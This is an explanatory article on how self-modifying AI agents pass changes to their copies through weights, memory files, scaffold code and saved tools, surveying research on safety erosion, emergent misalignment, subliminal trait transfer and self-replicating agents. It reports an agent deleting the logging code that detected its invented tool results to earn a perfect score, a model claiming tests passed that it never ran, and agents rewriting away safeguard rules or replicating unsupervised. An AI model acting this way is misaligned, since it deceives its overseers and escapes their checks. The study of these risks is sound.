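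The training data contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and that further training of any kind easily erodes it. The Absolute-Zero models are an imperfect test of this, because some of them started from base models, which haven't had the training that usually teaches a model to refuse. AgentGen is a better test. It trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had received that training, on planning tasks generated by a language model, and the resulting model was also less safe. SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on tasks suited to its current ability, became less safe too. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on 140 test tasks, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites.

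Shao and colleagues then ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models. They tested safety every 10 steps, and it trended downwards throughout. A short round of safety training raised one of the evolved models from 59.5% safe answers to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% it scored before it evolved.

The memory pathway changed no weights. Reading the strategies it had written was enough to cut the coding agent's refusals by nearly half. The agent failed at many of the requests it no longer refused, but the share of requests for which it produced successful malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions lowered that share to 13.1%.

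In a second memory test, Shao and colleagues wrote a history of past cases and customer ratings for each of 40 situations in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave it to seven leading models. Some models took the action that had earned good ratings in the past, even when it was wrong for the case at hand, in more than 60% of situations. In one, a medical agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the histories, no model did anything unsafe. In a longer simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. That one experience in its memory was enough to make its safety collapse by round 60, whereas the self-trained models had declined gradually.

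For the tool pathway, eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second could turn a weakness in that tool into damage. On average, 65.5% of runs ended unsafely. In 34.5% of all runs the tool was flawed, so a copy of the agent would inherit the flaw, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. Six models also had to package public software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time, but 69% when explicitly asked to check for safety. These tests have no "before" score, so they measure how careless the agents are but don't show that the agents got worse.

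The search produced a workflow that looks harmless but can select working malware over a mock-up that only prints messages. The workflow gets three answers from the model and picks the best, but its selection step favors detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than the mock-up.

*SEABench* (2026), a later benchmark for agents that change themselves, criticises the study for comparing agents before and after without tracing particular failures to particular changes. For the model pathway, Shao and colleagues also had no comparison model trained for equally long on data from elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning in general can make models refuse less often. The harm may therefore come from fine-tuning itself and have little to do with who wrote the data, though a lineage would inherit it either way.

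*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing heritability. Its agents save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. After an unsafe task, the researchers wiped the session, including the unsafe instruction, and kept only the skill library. They then gave the agent a harmless task. The agent repeated the harm in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method. Wiping the session removed the original cause, as the test for heritability requires, but the researchers didn't copy the agent.

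### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training data. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers have found the effect in many model families and sizes, even with rank-1 LoRA updates. They still disagree about why it happens.

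Part of the explanation seems to lie in what the parent model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell to zero, from 27.7% over three training runs without blocking. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no convincing case of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved.

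If that holds more widely, two siblings that train on the same bad data will tend to go wrong in similar ways, because they start from the same weights. For a self-training agent, the data might be a folder of code it wrote in a hurry and never reviewed. But in these experiments, people picked the data because it was bad. The experiments don't show how much bad material an agent would pick for itself, or whether a modest share of it among good examples would have the same effect.

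### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading through its training data and deleting anything objectionable may not be enough to protect an agent, as *subliminal learning* shows. Nief and colleagues describe the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give a model a system prompt telling it to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the rest, without the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the new model says "cat" far more often than before.

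The third condition above fails here because the prompt used to write the numbers differs from the prompt used in training. The cat prompt shifts which numbers the first model writes. To match those numbers without the prompt, the second model's weights have to change to produce a similar shift, and that change also makes the model favour cats. Deleting a system prompt restores the old behaviour because the prompt doesn't change the weights, but after fine-tuning the preference is in the weights and every copy inherits it. An agent that generates its practice data under a special instruction, such as one to please a demanding client, could pass on part of that instruction's effect in the same way.

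Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artifact of LoRA, because it peaked at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights directly. It also depended on the system prompt. One model chose wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it chose them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The effect could still matter for a lineage of agents, because LoRA is the cheap option for an agent on a rented server, and the agent's copies normally run with the same system prompt as their parent.

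Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model with 160 million parameters. They also tested how closely teacher and student must be related for transfer to occur. When the two were the same model, as they always are when an agent trains on its own output, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any untreated control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When they came from different model families, only 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

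A copy can also inherit traits more complex than a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a model to count letters and then had it answer ordinary questions unrelated to counting. A second copy that trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also steered a model to cheat at chess, which it did by tampering with the game, and had it write number sequences. Students that trained on the numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. For a third trait, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and the student did the same for 23.5% of such prompts.

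All of these students fell short of their teachers. The teacher had counted 95.2% of letters correctly and cheated in every game. Inheritance through training data is therefore partial, unlike inheritance through a copied file. Students can also inherit the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that students sometimes acquired a similar preference more strongly than the teacher's own.

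One proposed mechanism is that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed push to the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this by showing that when such a push can't induce a preference for an animal, that preference also fails to transfer to the student. But a steering vector can't fully explain how skills transfer. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model an arbitrary numerical function, and its student learned part of it from unrelated text. The best steering vector they could find matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on inputs outside the usual range.

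*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data failed in many cases to stop the trait from being passed on. A modified training procedure reduced the transfer and kept much of the useful learning.

### Moving a persona to other models

Some researchers have let a persona direct the fine-tuning that copies it. The persona, an "awakened" AI that dwells on recursion and becoming, came from a system prompt that had circulated on Reddit. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations to make it receptive to the persona. They then asked this model to say, as the persona, what a successor should preserve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned its answers into a specification and helped it generate 50 new conversations. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on those conversations alone, so the successor received none of the first model's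 fine-tuned weights.

To see what had reached the new weights, the researchers removed the persona's system prompt and had the model rate seven descriptions of its identity on a scale from −2 to +2. The table shows its rating of the awakened identity minus the average of its ratings of the other six.

| Model, without the persona's prompt | Preference for the awakened identity |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | −1.08 |
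| GPT-4o that the researchers had made receptive | +0.88 |
| GPT-4o trained on the persona's own 50 conversations | +1.38 |
| Original Llama 3.3 70B | +0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained on the same 50 conversations | +0.42 |

The preference clearly passed to the second GPT-4o, and only faintly, if at all, to Llama. But the second GPT-4o scored higher than its parent, which suggests that the preference grew stronger rather than being copied exactly. With four trials per model, the difference could also be noise.

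The researchers also had the original persona read 50 pairs of answers, one from itself and one from a descendant, and pick its own. When both had the persona's prompt, it was right 58% of the time against the GPT-4o child and 52% against the Llama child, where guessing would give 50%. The shared prompt is probably the main reason the answers were so hard to tell apart. When the child ran without it, the persona picked correctly 98% of the time. When GPT-4o with no fine-tuning received the prompt, the persona mistook that model's answers for its own in 39 of 50 pairs. The test therefore can't show that fine-tuning passed on the persona, and 50 pairs are too few to detect a modest difference.

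### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Most of this evidence covers a single generation. The studies of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning trained a model once and tested the result, and the persona directed its own copying only once. For weights, the main exceptions are SEAL's series of edits and the 200 steps of Absolute-Zero. Neither involved copying, but since copying a file doesn't change its contents, a model that updates itself 10 times ends up where a line of 10 self-training generations would. Both runs got worse in some respect over time. But they followed single lines of descent, so they can't show how far siblings would diverge.

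The best-known worry about many rounds of self-fine-tuning is *model collapse*. Hintze cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) as finding that training a language model on its own output can make it collapse. One way this could happen is that rare knowledge drops out by chance. Suppose that in each round a new model learns only from 10,000 answers by the previous one, and that one answer in 10,000 deals with some rare tax rule. The chance that a given round contains no such answer is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If the new model simply reproduces the answers it has seen, a rule that drops out never comes back. Over many rounds, the model loses more of its rare knowledge and its output becomes more uniform.

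The usual reply is that the rule is lost only if generated text replaces real text. If 1,000 of the 10,000 examples in every round are fresh and real, the tax rule will reappear about once in 10 rounds, and if the agent keeps an old real example of it in the training set, it will be there every round. An agent that fine-tunes itself is also less likely to lose the rule than one that trains a child model from scratch, because its starting weights already contain the rule, and a round that omits it won't necessarily erase it. The example agent receives new invoices and letters every day, so it has real data to mix in.

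Real data is less effective against a mistaken reward. In the bookkeeping example, repeated selection would push the share of short answers from 60% towards 100%. If half of each training set were real answers in the original proportions, the share would still rise but level off at about 71%.

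## How do edits to prompts and scaffold code become inherited errors?

An edit becomes inherited once the agent saves it in a file that its later sessions and copies load. The computer copies the file exactly, so any error comes from the rewriting. Editing text or code takes much less computation than fine-tuning, and an agent can do it even when its model runs on someone else's servers. Some agents test each edit to their code before they build on it, and their scores on programming benchmarks have risen sharply. But a test can catch only the harm it measures, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions may not test the result.

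### From an edit to an inherited change

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, keeps an agent's character and rules in a text file named SOUL.md. An edit to this file reaches the agent's copies in four steps:

1. When a session starts, the scaffold gives the model the contents of SOUL.md.
2. During the session, the agent decides that something in the file should change and writes a new version.
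3. The scaffold saves the new version over the old one.
4. The next session loads the new version, and so does any copy of the agent that receives the file.

The SOUL.md template tells the agent that it starts every session fresh, that its files are its memory, and that it should update them as it learns who it is. An edit to SOUL.md is heritable because a copy of a copy will still load it after the conversation that prompted it is over.

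Suppose the example agent's instructions contain a rule about payments, and the agent tidies them three times:

- Original: "Pay invoices under €500 without asking, but only if the supplier is on the approved list."
- First rewrite: "Pay invoices under €500 from approved suppliers without asking."
- Second rewrite: "Pay small invoices from known suppliers without asking."
- Third rewrite: "Pay small invoices without asking."

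The first rewrite is shorter and loses nothing. The second replaces "approved" with "known", which could include anybody who has written before, and turns a fixed limit into a matter of judgement. The third drops the supplier condition, so the agent now pays a fake €450 invoice from a stranger, whereas its ancestor would have asked first. Each rewrite is a passable summary of the version before it, and every copy matches the hash of its version. The current file contains no trace of the lost condition, so somebody has to compare it with the original to find the error.

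An agent can also lose a rule in one step. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md パーソナリティガイド*, the Japanese edition of the framework's guide to the file, offers a prompt that users can paste to make an agent less bland. The prompt tells the agent to rewrite SOUL.md, adopt strong opinions and delete every rule that sounds corporate. The rule about approved suppliers sounds corporate, so an owner who only wanted a livelier tone could end up with an agent, and later a lineage, that pays unapproved suppliers. The guide also recommends version control, which keeps every earlier version of the file, so the owner could restore the rule after noticing the loss.

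Lineages can start with different rules, because OpenClaw has published the template's privacy rule in two wordings and each lineage inherits the one its first agent received. Under one wording, private things stay private, with no exceptions. The other forbids leaking them into shared or public spaces, so an agent with that version might conclude that it is allowed to mention one client's debts in a direct message to another client.

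### Agents made of small text files

An OpenClaw agent's identity files total about 50 KB, like those of the example agent. The rest of what it needs is easy to get, since anyone can download the framework and the agent can reach a model over the internet instead of copying the weights. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up a terabyte, which is 20 million times the size of the identity files. A slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days to send the weights, but only a fraction of a second to send the identity files.

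The term *personality self-replicator*, which dates from early 2026, describes an agent that copies its identity files to another server and starts the copy running. In a harmless case, an owner asks her agent to do this, and while she sleeps it rents a virtual server through her account, downloads OpenClaw there, copies over SOUL.md and the other identity files, and starts the second agent. The worry is that agents will replicate unsupervised. Those that spread best would become more common, and because agents can also redesign themselves deliberately, they might improve faster than selection alone would allow. This is a forecast, and when the term appeared there was no good analysis of how reliably OpenClaw agents carry out long tasks. It was also often hard to tell whether an agent had acted by itself or on a person's instructions.

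Such agents can change a great deal and still work. In Hintze's simplest replicator, every substitution in the genome was lethal, because a computer has to execute the genome as a program. A language model reads SOUL.md, and can follow it despite misspellings, contradictions and missing paragraphs. An agent can also merge its files with those of an unrelated agent. The drawback is that an agent also keeps working when a rewrite drops a safeguard. If it starts paying every small invoice, it runs as smoothly as before and probably finishes its work sooner.

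People disagree about what such an agent replicates. Critics of the term argue that a persona usually comes from the prompt and the weights together, and that an OpenClaw agent is better described as a *scaffolded system*, meaning the code, memory, prompts and persona. In their view, the weights, a character, a single conversation and a scaffolded system can each replicate, with different degrees of fidelity. Defenders of the term reply that it refers to what the agent has to copy, which is a handful of files. Others want to distinguish what the prompt contributes to a character from what training contributes. They point out that Claude shows a fairly limited range of characters whatever the prompt. A replicator that relies on a leading company's model can rewrite its prompt freely, but it probably can't do much fine-tuning.

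The definition of inherited state settles part of this dispute. Weights that stay on a company's servers work like a remote tool, so the agent's descendants use them without inheriting them. Scaffold code isn't always inherited either. If the parent has patched its copy of OpenClaw and the child downloads a fresh one, the child inherits the parent's edits to SOUL.md but not the patch.

Moving to another framework can change the files as well. The migration tool for Hermes, Nous Research's agent framework, imports SOUL.md under the same name, but it converts the agent's saved notes into Hermes memory entries and merges the agent's command approval patterns into Hermes's list of permitted commands. A hash can show whether SOUL.md arrived unchanged, but not whether the converted notes still mean the same thing.

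### Rewriting the same text again and again

An agent that rewrites all its notes at once can lose most of them in a single step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this *context collapse*. They observed it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use apps such as email and a file system. The agent kept a file of strategies, which the model rewrote in full at every step. At step 60, the file held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes. This single case shows that collapse can happen, but not how often.

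Rewriting can also strip out detail more gradually. Zhang and colleagues use the term *brevity bias* for the tendency of repeated optimisation to produce short, generic prompts. They cite work on prompts for writing software tests, where successive rounds kept producing nearly the same bland instruction. The optimised prompts often kept the faults of the prompts they started from. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends keeping the file short, which may be good advice for a file about tone but is riskier for one that also holds payment rules.

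Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called ACE, which stores notes as separate items, each with its own identifier. The model attempts a task, draws lessons from the result, and writes a few new or corrected items, which ordinary program code merges into the file. Items that the update doesn't mention stay unchanged. ACE outperformed other methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. The model can still write a wrong item, though, and ACE's clean-up step removes items that are close in meaning. That step might treat two payment rules as duplicates when they differ only in the words "from approved suppliers".

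An agent that adapts by editing a text file can lose what it stored there, and far more suddenly than SEAL lost its earlier passages. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists immunity to catastrophic forgetting as an advantage of adapting text instead of weights, but this is true only of what the model learned in training, which editing a text file can't erase.

Repeated rewriting can also push a text in a particular direction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 retellings in which a language model saw only the previous version. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, 20 human-written texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

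Perez and colleagues call a value that chains approach from different starting points an *attractor*. To locate it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original:

*x*₅₀ = *I* + *s* *x*₀.

If the same line also describes each later set of 50 retellings, and *s* is between −1 and 1, then the property approaches *I*/(1 − *s*) whatever its starting value. The strength of the attractor is 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.4, the attractor is at 500 characters. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,100 after 50 retellings, 740 after 100 and 596 after 150.

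By this measure, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. The attractor was strongest for rude or disrespectful language, which quickly fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, whereas Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. The effect of a single retelling did not reliably predict the result at the end of the chain. When the models took inspiration from the texts, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but more toxic after nine.

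If instruction files behave in the same way, telling an agent to improve its notes is riskier than telling it to correct one line. Siblings that keep rewriting their files with the same model would grow more alike in style, and a lineage that switched models would start to drift in a different direction. But these were small models from 2024, and Perez and colleagues measured tone, difficulty and length, not whether particular facts or rules survived. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It has a model repeatedly translate a document through other languages and back, which distorts the information in it.

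### Scaffolds that rewrite their own code

Code is less forgiving than prose, because one misplaced character can stop a program from running. Researchers who let agents edit their own scaffolds therefore usually test the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes half its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. (They are a different Zhang and Hu from the pair who described context collapse.) Each round of their system works as follows:

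1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score and few existing children make an agent more likely to be the parent, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it passes.
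5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The language model stayed the same throughout, so only the scaffold could improve. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools, for example, and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%, so a lineage could switch models and still benefit from its ancestors' changes to the scaffold.

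The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two edits, in rounds 4 and 56, that lowered the score. Later edits more than made up for the losses. The system keeps an archive of older agents, so it can return to one when a branch goes badly. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, a bad edit made later improvements harder. An agent that overwrites its own scaffold has the same problem.

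The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. One is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by evaluating each candidate's whole branch of descendants. Another is Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own scaffold while working on a task.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Their system uses three kinds of self-modification.

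| Name | What the agent reads | What it tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | The record of one failed task | Fix the cause of that failure |
| Reaction-norm mutation | Its own records from two or more tasks, including a failure | Find a weakness that recurs across tasks |
| Cross-lineage hybridisation | Its own record and that of an agent from another lineage, on the same task | Adapt something useful from the other agent's approach |

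In hybridisation, an agent studies what another agent did and writes its own version. It doesn't splice in the other agent's code, despite what the name suggests.

More evidence should help an agent find the faulty part of its scaffold, because many parts could have caused a single failure. If a task depends on ten parts and only one is faulty, an agent that picks one at random to edit has a 10% chance of choosing the right one, and it may damage a part that worked. If a second failed task shares only three of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to 33%.

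The results fit this account. Starting from 50.8% on 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the same budget of 200 evaluations and 24 edits. It reached 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridisation. The gap between the two machines was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where they scored 78.3% and 73.3%, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limited them to few independent runs.

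An agent can also change its scaffold and its weights in the same loop. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) put one language model in charge of improving another. After each run, the first model reads the full record and either rewrites the second model's scaffold or trains a LoRA add-on for its weights. In all three experiments, it edited the scaffold until the gains stalled and then switched to training the add-on.

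| Task (higher scores are better) | Start | Best with scaffold edits only | Best with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a GPU | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The 70.1% figure may be too high. During weight training, the model was rewarded for writing programs that the system ran on the test cases, so part of the gain could come from fitting those cases. Hebbar and colleagues also don't compare the combination with weight training alone.

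A copy of such an agent needs both the scaffold and the add-on, since each developed around the other. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the pair can do well on the scoring program that guided them both and still be fragile if either part changes. A descendant that keeps the trained weights but moves to a new scaffold might lose much of the improvement, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Which harmful edits does testing catch?

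Testing is best at catching edits that break something basic. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first 10 tasks are enough to expose a child agent that can't edit files, and that child leaves no descendants. A large drop in score is also easy to see, but it only makes the child less likely to become a parent.

Small losses are much harder to detect. Liu and colleagues use a simplified model in which a scaffold has *L* parts, *d* of them are faulty, and each task needs *k* parts to work. The chance of solving a task is then

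((*L* − *d*) / *L*)^*k*.

If 10 of an agent's 100 parts are faulty, and a task succeeds only when all five parts it uses work, the agent's expected score is 0.90^5, or about 59%. An edit that breaks one more part lowers this to 0.89^5, or about 56%. But chance alone typically moves a score on 60 randomly drawn tasks by about six percentage points, so a test of that size would often miss the new fault. The agent could then pass it on to its descendants, along with any other faults that have a similar effect on the score.

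A benchmark also can't reveal harm to work it doesn't include. Liu and colleagues took the scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had evolved on Polyglot and tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from larger projects. It solved 13.3% of them, while the original scaffold solved 16.7%. In a set of 60 tasks, that would be a difference of two, which could be chance. The workflow search that Shao and colleagues studied is clearer evidence, since it weakened refusals while selecting for coding scores.

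Some edits raise the score by interfering with the test. In a further experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to stop its model from sometimes writing out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case, the model wrote that a set of software tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the scaffold added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call.

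One agent earned a perfect score after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector missed the tool results that the model was still inventing. Because the system favours parents with high scores, this agent was also more likely than others to have descendants, which would inherit both the fault and the broken detector. Zhang and colleagues could trace the score to this edit because the archive records every agent's code. They had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see them.

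Agents could test edits to identity files in a similar way. Before saving new instructions, the example agent could try them on a few fixed cases, such as the €450 invoice from a stranger, and compare its decisions with those it makes under the original version. That would catch the loss of the supplier rule, but not the loss of a rule that none of the cases tests. The OpenClaw template has a simpler safeguard, a line instructing the agent to tell the user whenever it changes SOUL.md. But that line is in SOUL.md, so a rewrite can remove it.

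## Are tool changes and environment shifts inherited?

A copy inherits a change to a tool only if the tool's files are copied with the agent. When a company updates a remote tool, or replaces the model behind an API (an interface that lets programs use an online service), every copy that uses it changes at once, but the agents don't pass the change on. A new host, task or user can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its inherited state. Such a shift can still have lasting effects on a lineage if the agent saves its response to a file, if selection favours agents that already differ, or if the agent alters the surroundings in which its copies then work.

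### Tools stored with the agent

Every copy of the example agent receives its currency script, including any bugs. Some agents write new tools as they work and save them for later, so a shortcut taken one day can be passed on for many generations.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents running on 11 leading models would reuse their own saved tools unsafely, building on the tool tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In each of 25 cases, the agent wrote a tool for one task and saved it with a description. When a similar but more sensitive task arrived, the agent retrieved the three tools whose descriptions matched best and decided whether to use one. GPT-5.2 reused a stored tool with an unsafe result in 24% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 56%, with the other models in between. The researchers didn't copy the agents, but a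 copy that received the saved tools would find them under the same descriptions.

Liu, Yu and colleagues report a rate of 0% for every model before self-evolution. Comparing later rates with this baseline shows little about stored tools, because the measure counts only reused tools and an agent with an empty library has none to reuse.

Agents also took in faults from outside. In another 371 cases, they searched for software on GitHub, a public site for source code, and found repositories containing planted malicious code. Depending on the model, the agents used the code in 82% to 95% of cases. A reminder that downloaded code and home-made tools may be unsafe cut this from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Seed-OSS-36B stayed at 89%. The reminder was less effective for home-made tools. Gemini's unsafe cases fell from 14 to 4 out of 25, Claude's stayed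 at 10, and Kimi K2's rose from 10 to 13. An agent that saves malicious code among its bundled tools passes it on like any other file.

### Remote tools and models behind an API

A change to a remote tool, such as the search provider's new ranking, affects all its users at once, whereas an inherited change starts with one agent and spreads only to its descendants. The choice of service is inherited, though. If one agent edits its settings to use a cheaper search service, its descendants will use that service, while its siblings stay with the old one.

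An agent that rents its model depends on the provider in the same way. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers use. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

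In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model). Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour windows and flagged only very large shifts. In tests on models they ran themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

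The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and no provider confirmed a particular change. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

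*Test Before You Deploy* contrasts temporary fluctuations in performance with silent updates, which can alter a service permanently. Even a permanent change needn't be heritable. If a provider replaces an old open-weight model, every agent that used the model through that provider has to use the replacement. But a copy that moves to a host still serving the old weights should recover without any edit to its identity files.

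### Identical weights, different results

The same weights can also perform differently on different hosts. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ran the official weights of three open models on its own machines and compared these reference results with those from commercial endpoints. On a tool-calling test, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on the company's machines but 22% at some endpoints. On a set of hard academic questions, GLM-5.2 scored half the reference result or less at its worst endpoints, because their output limits cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference results.

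Artificial Analysis' later comparison, *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, found that ten of the 15 providers came within four percentage points of the reference, but one reached only 78% of it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists possible causes, including quantisation, default settings, limits on context and output, and the software that interprets tool calls. An agent that runs its own model can avoid some of these differences by keeping its launch settings in the scaffold, so that copies inherit them.

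Even on one host, the same prompt can produce different answers. Models usually pick tokens at random (Section 1), but answers can vary even at *temperature zero*, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

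Providers process requests from many users together in batches. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on who else is using the service. It cites experiments in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs, and describes software that removes the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on different GPUs and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Identical copies are therefore most likely to choose different tokens when the probabilities fall in this middle range.

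Variation between runs isn't inherited, since every run starts from the same weights, but it makes inherited changes harder to detect. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing each task, two identical copies working independently will get different results on 48% of tasks (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so anyone comparing a copy with its parent has to run both many times.

### Plasticity and reaction norms

Biologists call it *phenotypic plasticity* when one genotype produces different characteristics in different environments. Some water fleas grow a pointed helmet if the water contains chemical traces of predators, while their genetically identical sisters in clean water don't. A genotype's *reaction norm* is the pattern of characteristics it produces across a range of environments. The German zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the term in 1909 in work on water fleas.

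An agent's reaction norm describes how the same inherited state behaves with different hosts, tasks and users. Suppose two versions of the example agent work for a client who answers questions within minutes, then for one who takes days, and then for the quick client again. The table gives invented figures for how many questions each version asks per 100 unclear invoices.

| Inherited state | Quick client | Slow client | Quick client again |
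|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Notes with the added line "Clients dislike questions" | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent with the original notes is plastic. It asks fewer questions when answers are slow and returns to its old behaviour when it works with the quick client again. The agent with the added line asks five questions whoever the client is, so its reaction norm is flat. Both versions ask the slow client five questions, so counting questions there would not distinguish them. A check for inherited changes should therefore cover more than one environment. The Mendel Gödel Machine's reaction-norm mutation applies a similar idea when it compares an agent's records from several tasks.

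If an agent doesn't go back to its old behaviour when its old environment is restored, it may have saved something to its files. It may also still be in a session that began in the changed environment.

### Goal drift within a session

Everything an agent has read and done in a session can influence its next step while it remains in the context. This can lead to *goal drift*, in which an agent moves away from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents they tested tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and faced pressure to abandon the goal. The agents also became more likely to continue patterns already in the context as it grew longer.

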